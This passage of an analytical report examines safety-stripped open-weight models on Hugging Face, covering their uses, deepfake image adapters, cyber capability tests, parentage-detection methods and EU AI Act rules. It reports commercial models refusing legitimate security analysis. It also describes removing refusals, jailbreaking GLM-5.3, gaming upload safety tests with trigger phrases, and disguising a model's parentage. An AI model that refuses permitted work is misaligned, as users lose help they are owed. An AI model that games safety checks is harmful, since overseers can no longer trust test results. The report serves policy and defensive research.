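Downloads are also concentrated in a few accounts. In Sokhansanj's data, mradermacher alone received 21.5% of downloads, five accounts received 60.6%, and 20 accounts received 85.8%. (The paper's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, but 5% would be 65 accounts, and 20 accounts already received more than 85%.)

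Sokhansanj also calculated that quantised copies received only 10.1% of downloads, which would make redistributors much less important than their output suggests. That is hard to reconcile with mradermacher's share, because the account mainly publishes quantised copies. The calculation relied on labels and treated any model without one as unquantised, so it probably missed many quantised copies. A hub that wanted to talk to the people behind most of the supply would need to contact only a few accounts, though how much removing those accounts would achieve is a separate question.

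### What a keyword search can't find

All of these searches depend on somebody advertising the missing refusals, so they can't find safety-degraded models. Someone who accidentally weakens a model's refusals while training it on code or medical conversations describes it in the model card as a coding or medical model. Sushi-Coder, a programming model, lost 13.5 points on safety in Han and Takahashi's audit, but its name wouldn't bring it up in a search for uncensored models.

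Following the links between models would help only a little. The method Lin and colleagues used can detect a model trained on a harmful dataset, but accidental damage usually comes from harmless datasets. They also report that it tends to miss uncensored models and datasets when most of their relatives are censored. A damaged fine-tune of an ordinary chat model, trained on ordinary data, would look safe under this method.

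Accidental cases could easily outnumber deliberate ones. Laufer and colleagues found about 191,000 recorded links between fine-tunes and their parent models on Hugging Face. Nobody has measured how many of those fine-tunes lost most of their refusals by accident, but a rate of 2%, for illustration, would mean about 3,800 models, more than all the originals that 10a Labs found.

Measuring the share of fine-tunes that are safety-stripped would require testing randomly chosen fine-tunes alongside their parent models. With a sample of 1,000 and a true rate near 2%, the estimate would normally be within about one percentage point of it. Lin and colleagues say installing a model takes at least ten minutes, so installing all 1,000 would take one machine at least a week.

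## What are safety-stripped models used for?

Most of the recorded use of safety-stripped models is sexual role-play, erotic fiction and general chat. Criminals also use some of them, but researchers have documented few cases in which a safety-stripped model clearly caused harm. Evidence is limited because a downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, and neither its developer nor the hub sees the prompts. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence: download counts, software that calls the models, services that sell access to them, and requests that people type into online demos.

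Download counts are the weakest evidence of how these models are used. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads for each uncensored model they studied, but the most popular ones were original releases from developers such as Mistral AI. A download also doesn't show what the person wanted the model for.

### What publishers advertise

Lin and colleagues searched the tags and descriptions of their 11,598 uncensored models for words that describe a purpose. They found at least one purpose for 97% of the models, and many had several. When they checked 100 models by hand, the purposes they had assigned were right for 93.

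| Advertised purpose | Models | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
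| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

Sex is far more common than hacking in this list. The paper calls all ten purposes "malicious functionalities", which is hard to defend for medical advice and debatable for erotic fiction. The counts also give more weight to models that other accounts have repackaged many times, because about three-quarters of the 11,598 are quantised copies. They show what publishers offer, which may differ from how people use the models.

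### Software built on text models

Code is better evidence of use, because someone took the trouble to build something. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that run on an uncensored model, default to one or recommend one. General-purpose chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs another 16%. Adult role-play and storytelling made up about 6% (92 applications).

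The company classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous, because they could serve lawful or harmful purposes. It classed none as harmless, so a program that summarises documents with an uncensored model counts as ambiguous.

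As with the company's count of models, an AI system did the sorting in one pass and nobody checked a sample by hand. The categories suggest that the system applied a broad definition of malice. Cybersecurity tools, malware generators and adult applications total at most 358, so even if all of them were malicious, at least 53 of the 411 must be something else, such as chatbots.

Lin and colleagues got a much lower figure from a smaller search. Two security professionals spent seven days reading 1,045 GitHub repositories and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged most benign and only 14 (6%) malicious, none of them for hacking. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling, a category that included a chatbot trained to imitate Hitler. The chatbot answered nearly all of 192 racist prompts, while two ordinary models refused more than 90% of them.

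The gap between 25% and 6% probably has several causes. Lin and colleagues searched only for model names, while 10a Labs also searched for terms and topics describing applications, which may have turned up more tools advertised for hacking. The 10a Labs search is also more recent. It is safest to conclude that a minority of these applications are openly built for harm, and that estimates of that share depend heavily on who classifies them.

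Few of the applications seem to have many users. Together they had about 11,600 stars, an average of seven each. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again. The 109 applications built on models from Huihui-ai, a prolific producer, had more than a third of the total. One GitHub account published a hacking assistant with 201 stars and a malware generator with 25. Those stars show some interest in such tools, but not whether anyone used them in an attack.

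It is also unclear how many developers wanted a model without refusals, since some may have picked one because it was easy to install. 10a Labs calls the missing safeguards a deliberate choice in these applications. But it attributes the Dolphin family's use in 30% of the applications mainly to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models on a personal computer. Ollama offers Dolphin in its standard catalogue, so a developer can install it with one command.

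### Paid services and criminal forums

Some websites charge for access to uncensored models. Lin and colleagues started from 853 sites in online directories that advertised uncensored AI, and identified the models behind 65 of them from settings pages, user discussions and network traffic. They confirmed that 52 used at least one open uncensored model. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 hacking help or malicious code, and 8 adult storytelling. Some offered more than one. Two of the seven directories listed only adult chatbots, so the real share of role-play sites is probably lower.

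These sites show that people pay for derivatives. They are weaker evidence that the derivatives do something other models can't, since 71% of the sites also offered an ordinary or closed model, such as GPT-4o. Nearly half (25 of the 52) used an uncensored model commercially in breach of its licence.

The most troubling case in the study is Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users. It ran on two Dolphin models, which it had renamed. Earlier reporting had found role-play prompts on the service that were associated with child sexual abuse. Muah.AI banned such prompts and had begun removing them, but users found ways around the ban, such as by having an adult character play a child. Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts that mentioned paying for a membership, which cost $19.99 to $99.99 a month.

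The same researchers narrowed 16,106 listings on three underground forums to 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty of these promoted finished products, while the rest explained how to build one at home. One user shared a script and recommended four uncensored models for generating malicious code. But the sellers of WormGPT, one of the best-known criminal chatbots, said it ran on GPT-J, which had no safety training to remove.

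Reports of individual misuse are mostly second-hand. In NPR's report on abliterated models, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls was advised to try Heretic, the free stripping tool. Neither account establishes that an attack or a scam followed. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism centre NCITE, worries more about the models' tone than the information they provide, because some cheerfully encourage users who talk about violence. That could matter for an isolated person, but so far the concern is based on demonstrations.

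### Hacking with newer models

Most of this evidence concerns weak models. The model that Lin and colleagues most often found behind paid services, MythoMax-L2-13b, is based on Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Newer open-weight models are far more capable, so the modest harm recorded so far may be a poor guide to the harm that stripped versions of them will do.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is the clearest example. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had restricted its own Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026) summarises the main results in *Open weights, no brakes*. In one test, the models had to build a complete, working attack that exploited a known bug in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%)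 and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). In a second test, on 100 tasks in other open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, succeeded in none.

A known bug usually has a fix, so an exploit for it mainly threatens people who haven't updated their software. But one of Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

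These tests all took place in isolated environments, so they measure what the model can do rather than how people have used it. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with GLM, so it has an interest in the comparison. But twelve days earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published its own assessment, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

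GLM-5.3 is a developer's own release, not a community derivative, but its results show what someone gets by removing its refusals, which Vonk says costs about $1,200. Many attackers wouldn't need to remove them. Fasano and colleagues got past the original model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, which failed against the Claude models they tested. A stripped copy would save an attacker some failed attempts, but most of the danger is already present in the original.

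### Images of real people

The evidence of harmful intent is much stronger for image models than for chat models. Unlike chat models, many image models aren't trained to refuse requests. Their developers rely on leaving explicit pictures out of the training data or on attaching a separate filter. A person who modifies an image model for abuse is therefore often adding an ability, such as drawing nudity or a particular person's face.

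*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford study, found almost 35,000 derivatives on Hugging Face and Civitai that were made to depict identifiable people. Most were on Civitai, and together they had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Nearly all of them (96%) depicted women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the models were LoRA adapters, which a user can train in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 pictures.

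These adapters are closer to harm than an uncensored chatbot because each targets a specific person. The count covers models that can produce someone's likeness, and not every user makes sexual images with them, but many of the publishers signaled that sexual images were the purpose.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) measured what people ask for by putting their own image-editing demos on Hugging Face Spaces and recording what visitors submitted. The demos always returned an error message instead of an image. Both researchers work with AI Forensics, a European organisation that investigates technology platforms.

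In one week, the researchers collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. An AI model sorted them, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. The model classed 73% of the submissions as sexual. Of these sexual requests, 83% (about 650, or 61% of all submissions) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. Minors were the target of 6.7% of the sexual requests (about 50, or 5% of all submissions).

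Only 3.6% of the requests involved a well-known person. Bouchaud and Semenzin didn't recognise the people in the rest, and couldn't tell how many were real and how many were AI-generated. The number of visitors is also unknown, because the demos deliberately didn't log accounts or IP addresses.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call their 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because they hadn't advertised the demos as sexual. That is plausible, but the figure could also be too high. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and each attempt would count as a separate submission. People who want to undress a stranger also have fewer other tools than people who only want to remove a background, so their requests would concentrate in places with little moderation. The experiment is good evidence that many people go to a hub for this purpose, though the exact share is less certain.

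It is also weak evidence about community derivatives in particular, because the demos had no working model behind them. In a separate test, Bouchaud and Semenzin asked each of the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces to undress an AI-generated person. Seven did so in response to one plain request. The models were chosen by the Spaces' ranking, so some may be original releases from large developers, which anyone could use this way without modifying them.

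The Spaces themselves added almost no protection. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had an AI model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the output for explicit content, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture. They also found Spaces and models built specifically to undress people, and posts on the hub that compared such services by price and how well they preserved the victim's face. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted to ban such systems.

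### Lawful uses

Fiction is probably the largest lawful use. Erotic role-play and stories are legal for adults in many countries if they don't sexualise minors, or real people without their consent. A crime novelist may also want violence that an ordinary chatbot tones down or refuses to write. Bouchaud and Semenzin similarly object to AI-generated sexual images only when they show real people who haven't agreed to them.

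Security work is the best-documented case of refusals obstructing legitimate work. In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an attacker using an autonomous AI agent had accessed some of its internal datasets and credentials. To analyse the logs with an AI model, its staff had to submit large amounts of real attack code. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), the safeguards on commercial models blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which also kept the sensitive data in-house.

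*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused when the author's team asked for a security scan of a program called OpenWorker.

These two cases support access to capable open-weight models, but they don't show that defenders need stripped ones. GLM-5.2 was an ordinary release and still worked for Hugging Face. A derivative without refusals would help only where the original refuses legitimate requests. Some producers think this happens often enough to justify building such derivatives. Lin and colleagues found 1,390 models built for professional tasks such as coding, medicine and offensive security, where ordinary questions are more likely to trigger refusals.

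Police and researchers use such models too. Hunter told NPR that law enforcement may use them to simulate possible terrorist attacks, and Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said they can help catch criminals. Scientists who study refusal need models with and without it, as in the experiments that located refusal in a model's activations. Lin and colleagues used answers from uncensored models to build a set of test questions and responses for other researchers.

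Vetted access to a closed model can meet some of these needs. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Such access works for a company with a security team and a contract, but is less useful to a novelist, an independent researcher, or anyone who can't send confidential data to another company.

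Weidmann, Heretic's developer, compares AI models to search engines, which criminals also use, and argues that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". The search engine comparison applies better to a model that retrieves information than to one that can carry out a cyberattack with little supervision.

Nobody has measured how much of the total use is lawful and how much is harmful. The available studies suggest the split varies a great deal by type of model. Most of the text applications that Lin and colleagues read were benign, while most of the requests to the AI Forensics demos would have been abusive if the person pictured was real.

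### What does a ready-made copy add?

Even clear misuse of a stripped model doesn't show how much harm the model caused, because the same person might have managed without it. The extra harm that results from its being available is called its marginal risk. In simplified form:

marginal risk = number of people who try × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success

Suppose 1,000 people want help with a scam. 300 succeed with a stripped model, and 280 would have succeeded without it. The model was involved in 300 scams, but its marginal contribution is 20. That contribution depends on what people would otherwise have used, which varies from user to user.

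Someone with moderate technical skill could strip a small model themselves, so a ready-made copy saves them very little. Heretic automates the work, and Schwartz told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough. The saving is larger for the most capable models. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion weights, which would take up roughly 377 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. If removing the refusals from a model of similar size costs $1,200, one person can pay that and upload the result so that others don't have to. Those users would still need to rent or own the hardware to run it.

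Someone without that skill could try to trick an ordinary model. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and make sexual deepfakes of children despite the safeguards. The company behind a closed chatbot can notice this, close the account and give records to the police, but it can't do so for a model on someone's own computer. For this user, the stripped model's main advantage may be privacy, along with the time saved on failed attempts. An ordinary open-weight model is just as private but refuses more often.

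This reasoning suggests that a stripped copy helps unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, who gain little from it. Some evidence suggests that convenience affects how many people use such models. 10a Labs found that the number of new GitHub applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before Heretic increased the supply of models, and coincided with improvements to Ollama. Developers seem to have responded more to easier installation than to a wider choice of models. 10a Labs also found 110 applications connected to Telegram, where people can use an uncensored model by messaging it. These figures measure software, not harm, but they are evidence against the view that packaging makes no difference because anyone could do the work.

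Stripping a model doesn't make it more capable, so marginal risk also depends on how capable the parent is. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A shorter gap gives defenders less time to fix vulnerabilities that closed models find before attackers can find them with open ones.

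People who study open models disagree about how much this matters. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most cybercriminals aren't held back by any single task, such as finding a bug, so testing a model on one such task is a poor measure of the danger. A private AI agent could help them across many tasks, from breaking into a network to spreading through it, with no company watching. On this view, the danger comes from combining moderate skill with privacy, and a stripped model offers both.

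Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, starts from the opposite position. In early autumn, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect. Lambert thought that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, attacks would have increased faster but without a sudden jump. One reason is that finding a flaw is only part of an attack. A criminal with a browser exploit still has to get people to visit the page that contains it.

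A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which some called "Black October". Lambert still largely holds the earlier view but is "nervous about it". The events don't settle the question, because a disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first, possibly with AI, and public reports rarely establish which model an attacker used. An investigator would need to know that the attacker used an open-weight model, that it no longer refused harmful requests, and that the original model wouldn't have done the same job. Nobody has yet published such evidence for a large set of incidents.

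For images, the comparison is different because the alternatives require more effort from the abuser. Before these models existed, making a convincing fake nude of a classmate took some skill with photo-editing software. Now an abuser only has to download an adapter or upload a photograph to a Space in a browser. Removing one tool would not stop every abuser, because other undressing services exist. But many people who use these demos may have little skill or persistence, and small obstacles could stop some of them.

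An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to focus on securing computer systems. That is a reasonable response to hacking, where a software company can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. It doesn't help someone whose photograph another person has turned into a sexual image, because they could have fixed nothing beforehand.

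## What do publishers disclose, and can a model's parentage be checked without them?

Most publishers on Hugging Face disclose little about their models. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) draws on data collected in July 2024 on 760,460 models. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) covers 456,545 models that were ready to use in June 2024. The table combines their figures with one from Laufer and colleagues, who covered 1.86 million models in 2025.

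| What the publisher provides | Share of models | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 67.0% | Laufer and colleagues |
| A licence | 37.8% | Stalnaker and colleagues |
| Any evaluation | 15.9% | Chakraborti and colleagues |
| The name of at least one parent | 15.4% | Stalnaker and colleagues |
| The name of a training dataset | 9.9% | Stalnaker and colleagues |
| Risks or limitations | 2.2% | Chakraborti and colleagues |

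These figures don't measure safety testing directly. A publisher could report a test of refusals in the evaluation or risks section, but most evaluations measure how well a model does its task, and a risks section may contain only a general warning. The share of models with a reported safety test is therefore probably closer to 2% than to 16%.

### What model cards contain

Many of the models outside the 15.4% have no parent to disclose, and many are practice exercises. For example, more than 5,600 models in the July 2024 data share the name ppo-LunarLander-v2. It is unclear how many real derivatives leave the field empty.

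Even when a publisher fills in the parent field, the entry may not identify the parent. Stalnaker and colleagues couldn't match 2,501 of the parent entries to any known model, and 675 models named themselves as their own parent. In 16,477 cases the publisher gave a model's name without the account it came from, which is ambiguous for a name like "roberta-base", shared by the well-known model and 39 others. Most of these problems look like typing errors and renamed pages rather than deception, but they suggest that the hub wasn't checking the entries.

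Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Such phrases appear on fine-tunes and adapters but not on merges or quantised copies, so training software probably writes them. A short card would be enough if it linked to the parent and explained what had changed. Software can fill in the training settings, but not why someone made the model or whether it still refuses harmful requests.

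Popular models are better documented, but still incompletely. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, studied 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They used a tool that turns a model's page into a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into the model. About 73% of the models had a licence and 39% named a dataset. By comparison, *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that 7.1% of all Hugging Face models declare their training data.

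On average, the documentation expected in a model card was only 19.5% complete. The standard is demanding because the tool also checks for details such as a model's degree of autonomy, which was missing for all 97,940 models. The figures for individual fields are therefore more informative than the overall scores.

### Why damaged models may be the larger gap

People who deliberately remove a model's refusals usually have a reason to disclose it, because users and some redistributors search for "uncensored" and the label brings downloads.

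Keyword searches can't show how common such labels are, because they find only models that have one. Lin and colleagues also followed the links between models, and still found an advertised purpose for 97% of the models they flagged. Most publishers of stripped models seem to give some sign of what they have made, though a simple search may miss it.

Someone who accidentally weakens a model's refusals may not know it, and would have to test for the change before they could disclose it.

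Chakraborti and colleagues found that evaluation and risk disclosure tend to go together. Among 7,092 models with published training data, those with an evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of having their risks described, after allowing for size, popularity and other differences. This may only mean that careful publishers do both.

However, testing a model's skills doesn't seem to be enough to ensure that its publisher describes its risks. The same researchers looked at 789 models from Hugging Face's language model leaderboard. All had test scores, but publishers described risks for only 8.7% of them. Publishers were less likely to describe risks for models that scored higher, with an increase of one standard deviation in accuracy associated with 53% lower odds.

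The work involved is probably part of the reason. Individuals had published 87.6% of the ready-to-use models, and respondents to a Hugging Face survey about model cards called the risks section the longest and hardest to complete.

Merges add another way to lose information. Someone can combine an "uncensored" model with two ordinary ones, list all three parents correctly and say nothing about refusals. The next person to use the merge sees only its card, unless they follow the links to the parents' cards.

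The larger gap is therefore probably in degraded fine-tunes and merges, though the evidence is indirect because nobody has tested a random sample of them. If so, asking publishers for a test result would reveal more than asking whether they removed safety training, since most of those answers are already public.

### How a parentage test works

When a publisher doesn't name a model's parent, others can look for it by comparing the model with possible parents. Developers start training from random weights, so models trained separately end up with different weights and different patterns of word choice. A derivative remains similar to its parent in both respects.

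The tester starts by assuming that two models are unrelated, then asks how surprising their resemblance would be if that were true. A test based on outputs could work like this:

1. Send both models the same prompts and count how often they choose the same next word.
2. Repeat this with models known to be unrelated, to find the normal rate of agreement.
3. Calculate how likely unrelated models would be to agree as often as the suspected pair.
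4. If that probability is below a limit chosen in advance, conclude that the two are related.

Suppose unrelated models agree on an average of 500 out of 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. If the suspected pair agrees on 600, that is more than six standard deviations above the average. The chance of unrelated models agreeing that often is less than one in a billion.

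The calculation depends on a fair comparison group. Two unrelated programming models may agree more often than a programming model and a storytelling model because they were trained on similar material.

The limit also has to be stricter when there are many possible parents. With a 1% chance of a false match in each comparison, checking a model against 1,000 unrelated ones would produce about ten false matches. Dividing the limit by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.001% here, keeps the chance of any false match at about 1%.

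A tester who has the files can compare weights instead. A common measure is the cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. For two random lists of n numbers, the cosine is typically within about 1/√n of zero. For a matrix with 16.8 million weights, that is about 0.0002, so even a cosine of 0.01 would be very unlikely by chance. Trained weights aren't purely random, so here too the tester needs real unrelated models for comparison.

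### Finding a model's relatives

Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena developed a test of a model's parentage that uses only the model's outputs. In *Witness Overlap* (2026), Li, Zeng and colleagues tried it on 176 language models from 16 families. The test identified 146 of 160 pairs of an original and its derivative, and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

One error in 2,400 is very good for a single comparison, but checking one upload against 1,000 unrelated models would still produce 0.4 false matches on average. A match is a reason to look more closely at the two models, but it isn't conclusive by itself.

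Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, reduce each model to a fingerprint of 128 numbers. They send the model 600 prompts, use a second model to turn each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and compress the result into the fingerprint. Models with similar fingerprints tend to be related. A hub could store the fingerprints and compare each new upload's fingerprint with them, without rerunning the older models.

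The researchers took 83 related pairs from Hugging Face's family trees and 83 random pairs, and trained a classifier on four-fifths of them. The best version classified 93.4% of the remaining pairs correctly. Given one related pair and one random pair, it would rate the related pair as more closely related about 99% of the time. However, the test set had only about 33 pairs, and two models picked at random are usually easy to recognize as unrelated.

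Wu and colleagues attribute many of the false matches to gaps in the hub's records. This explanation is plausible when both models are from Alibaba's Qwen family, but less convincing for Falcon-7b-instruct, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi that the classifier matched with a Qwen programming model.

The fingerprints can also supply details missing from a model card. The cards for Vicuna-7b and Orca-2-13b list Llama as the source but omit the version. Vicuna's fingerprint was closest to those of the Llama base models, and Orca's was closest to those of the Llama chat models.

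### Telling parent from child

Both tests are symmetric, meaning A resembles B as much as B resembles A. Upload dates often settle which model came first, but someone may publish a model long after making it.

To tell which of two models is the parent, Li and colleagues use a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose the parent is at (0, 0) on a map, one fine-tune is at (1, 0), and a second fine-tune, the witness, is at (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the two fine-tunes are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The directions from the first fine-tune to the parent and the witness are 45° apart, so their cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The model with the lower cosine is the parent.

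Real models have billions of dimensions instead of two, but the pattern holds because separate fine-tunes usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions. The average cosine was 0.02 when measured from the parent and 0.55 when measured from the child.

With one witness, the method correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions about language models. Averaging over every available witness raised this to 99.4%. For image-generating models, of which there were only 20, the method was correct 85% of the time with one witness, and a variant of it was correct 90% of the time.

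The rule works when

ρ < λ/2

where ρ is the cosine between the two fine-tunes' changes, seen from the parent, and λ is the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. It can therefore fail if the two fine-tunes changed in similar ways, or if the child changed much less than the witness. All 73 errors among 1,542 tests of the main version broke this condition. A light edit such as abliteration could be a hard case for the same reason, especially if the witness is another abliterated copy.

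The method also works only on models already known to be related, and it needs at least one witness. It is worse at distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs, where its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two kinds of pair) is 82.4%. The labels used to score it came from what publishers had declared on Hugging Face, so some of them may be wrong.

### Merges, quantised copies and disguise

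Merges are only partly traceable. Li and colleagues merged pairs of fine-tunes that shared an original parent, and their method identified the merge as the descendant in about 96% to 97% of decisions with one witness. But the method doesn't reveal which models were merged, a serious gap because the most useful fact about a merge may be that one of them was "uncensored". The evaluation of LLM DNA has no separate test of merges.

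Quantisation causes fewer problems for parentage tests. When Li and colleagues reduced every model in three families to 8 bits per weight, the main version of their test was still right 97.0% of the time with one witness. Wu and colleagues ran their larger models in 8-bit form, so their results already include some compression. Many copies made for laptops use 4 bits, which loses more detail. Comparing weights also requires converting the files to a common format, whereas a test of outputs can use the compressed model as it is.

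Nobody has shown that these methods withstand a determined attempt to disguise a model's parentage. Witness Overlap still worked when Li and colleagues added random noise to a child model's weights or set up to half of them to zero, but they say they did not validate it against deliberate tampering. For example, someone could reorder a model's internal units and adjust the next layer to match. The model would behave the same, but a number-by-number comparison of weights would fail unless the tester undid the reordering.

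Reordering wouldn't fool a test of outputs, but further training might. When Wu and colleagues trained a Llama model on just ten maths examples, its fingerprint moved 0.69 units from the original. With 10,000 examples it moved only slightly further, to 0.80, and kept most of its overall pattern. Strings of random words worked at least as well as ordinary questions for detecting related models. A tester could therefore use new prompts each time, which would make it harder to train a model to evade the test.

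Most hobbyists have little reason to hide a model's parent, because a well-known name attracts users. The main exception may be someone who wants to avoid the terms of the parent's licence.

### Testing safety at upload

Once a hub knows a model's parent, it could send both models the same harmful requests and compare how often they comply. It would need to test each parent only once. Testing each upload would take about as much work as running LLM DNA, which needs 600 prompts and one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory were enough for models with up to 30 billion weights.

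Hugging Face grew by about 2,500 models a day in the first seven months of 2026. If each test took half an hour, including loading the model, testing every new model would take 52 GPUs running around the clock. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $1.4 million a year. Testing only the models that reach 200 downloads, about 14% of them, would cut the cost to roughly $200,000. Very large models would cost more to test. GLM-5.2, for example, would need at least five such GPUs even at 4 bits per weight.

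A test of this size would catch large losses but not small ones. Suppose the hub uses 330 requests, as in HEx-PHI, and the parent complies with 5% of them. If the derivative complies with 20%, the gap is about six times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. If the derivative complies with 8%, the gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error and could easily be noise. Wrongly flagging 1% of undamaged models would also produce about 25 false alarms a day.

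Comparing a model only with its immediate parent would miss damage that the parent already had. If the parent's safety training was removed, a fine-tune of it may comply just as often and so appear unchanged. The original base model is no better for comparison, because it never had safety training. The hub would need to find the developer's chat version and compare against that, as Han and Takahashi did in their audit. This is harder when the record of the model's ancestry is incomplete.

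The fine-tuning experiments described earlier point to two more sources of error. A judging model can mistake a broken model's useless answers for harmful ones, and the measured loss depends on which harmful requests the hub chooses.

A publisher could cheat by training a model to refuse the test requests and comply with others, or to comply only after a particular phrase. The hub could make this harder by keeping its requests secret and changing them often. Some files wouldn't run automatically. An adapter has to be loaded with the right parent, and Wu and colleagues left out of one experiment 11 models that had disappeared or wouldn't run. A refusal test also wouldn't help with an image adapter made to depict a real person, since many image models don't refuse requests to begin with.

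For a model labelled "uncensored", the test would mostly confirm the label. It would be more useful to someone who had accidentally damaged a model, especially if they saw the result before publishing and could still repair the model.

### A match doesn't name anyone

A parentage test links one file to another, and a safety test measures how a file behaves. Neither can show who made the file or whether the account that uploaded it belongs to its maker.

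Documentation can name a model's supplier without showing who that is. Nearly all of the 97,940 models that Erfan and colleagues studied had an entry for the supplier, presumably because an account name such as "l3utterfly" is enough to fill it. A test could confirm that l3utterfly's model comes from Mistral 7B, but finding the person behind the name would take other information, such as the hub's account records.

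## When does EU law hold a modifier responsible?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, rarely makes people who modify models responsible for the result. Its rules for general-purpose models apply only to modifiers who have used a very large amount of computing power, which hobbyists almost never do. A separate ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems that make sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. Neither the rules nor the ban covers most language models whose safeguards have been removed.

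### Who counts as a provider

The AI Act separates models from systems. A model is the trained core, which for an open-weight release means the weights. A system adds whatever a person needs to use the model, such as a chat window. In both cases, most duties fall on the provider, the individual or organisation that develops the model or system and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Someone can be a provider even if they charge nothing for the model or live outside the EU.

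The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply these definitions to hubs. Someone who develops a model and uploads it to another company's hub is the model's provider, and first uploading the model for direct download normally counts as placing it on the market. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

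A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission includes models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

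The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", a term for dangers specific to the most advanced models. Providers of those models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

### The one-third test

Under the Act, fine-tuning can create a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the person who did it becomes the new model's provider. The Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is training compute, the number of operations used in training. A downstream modifier, the EU's term for someone who changes another party's general-purpose model, becomes a provider if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

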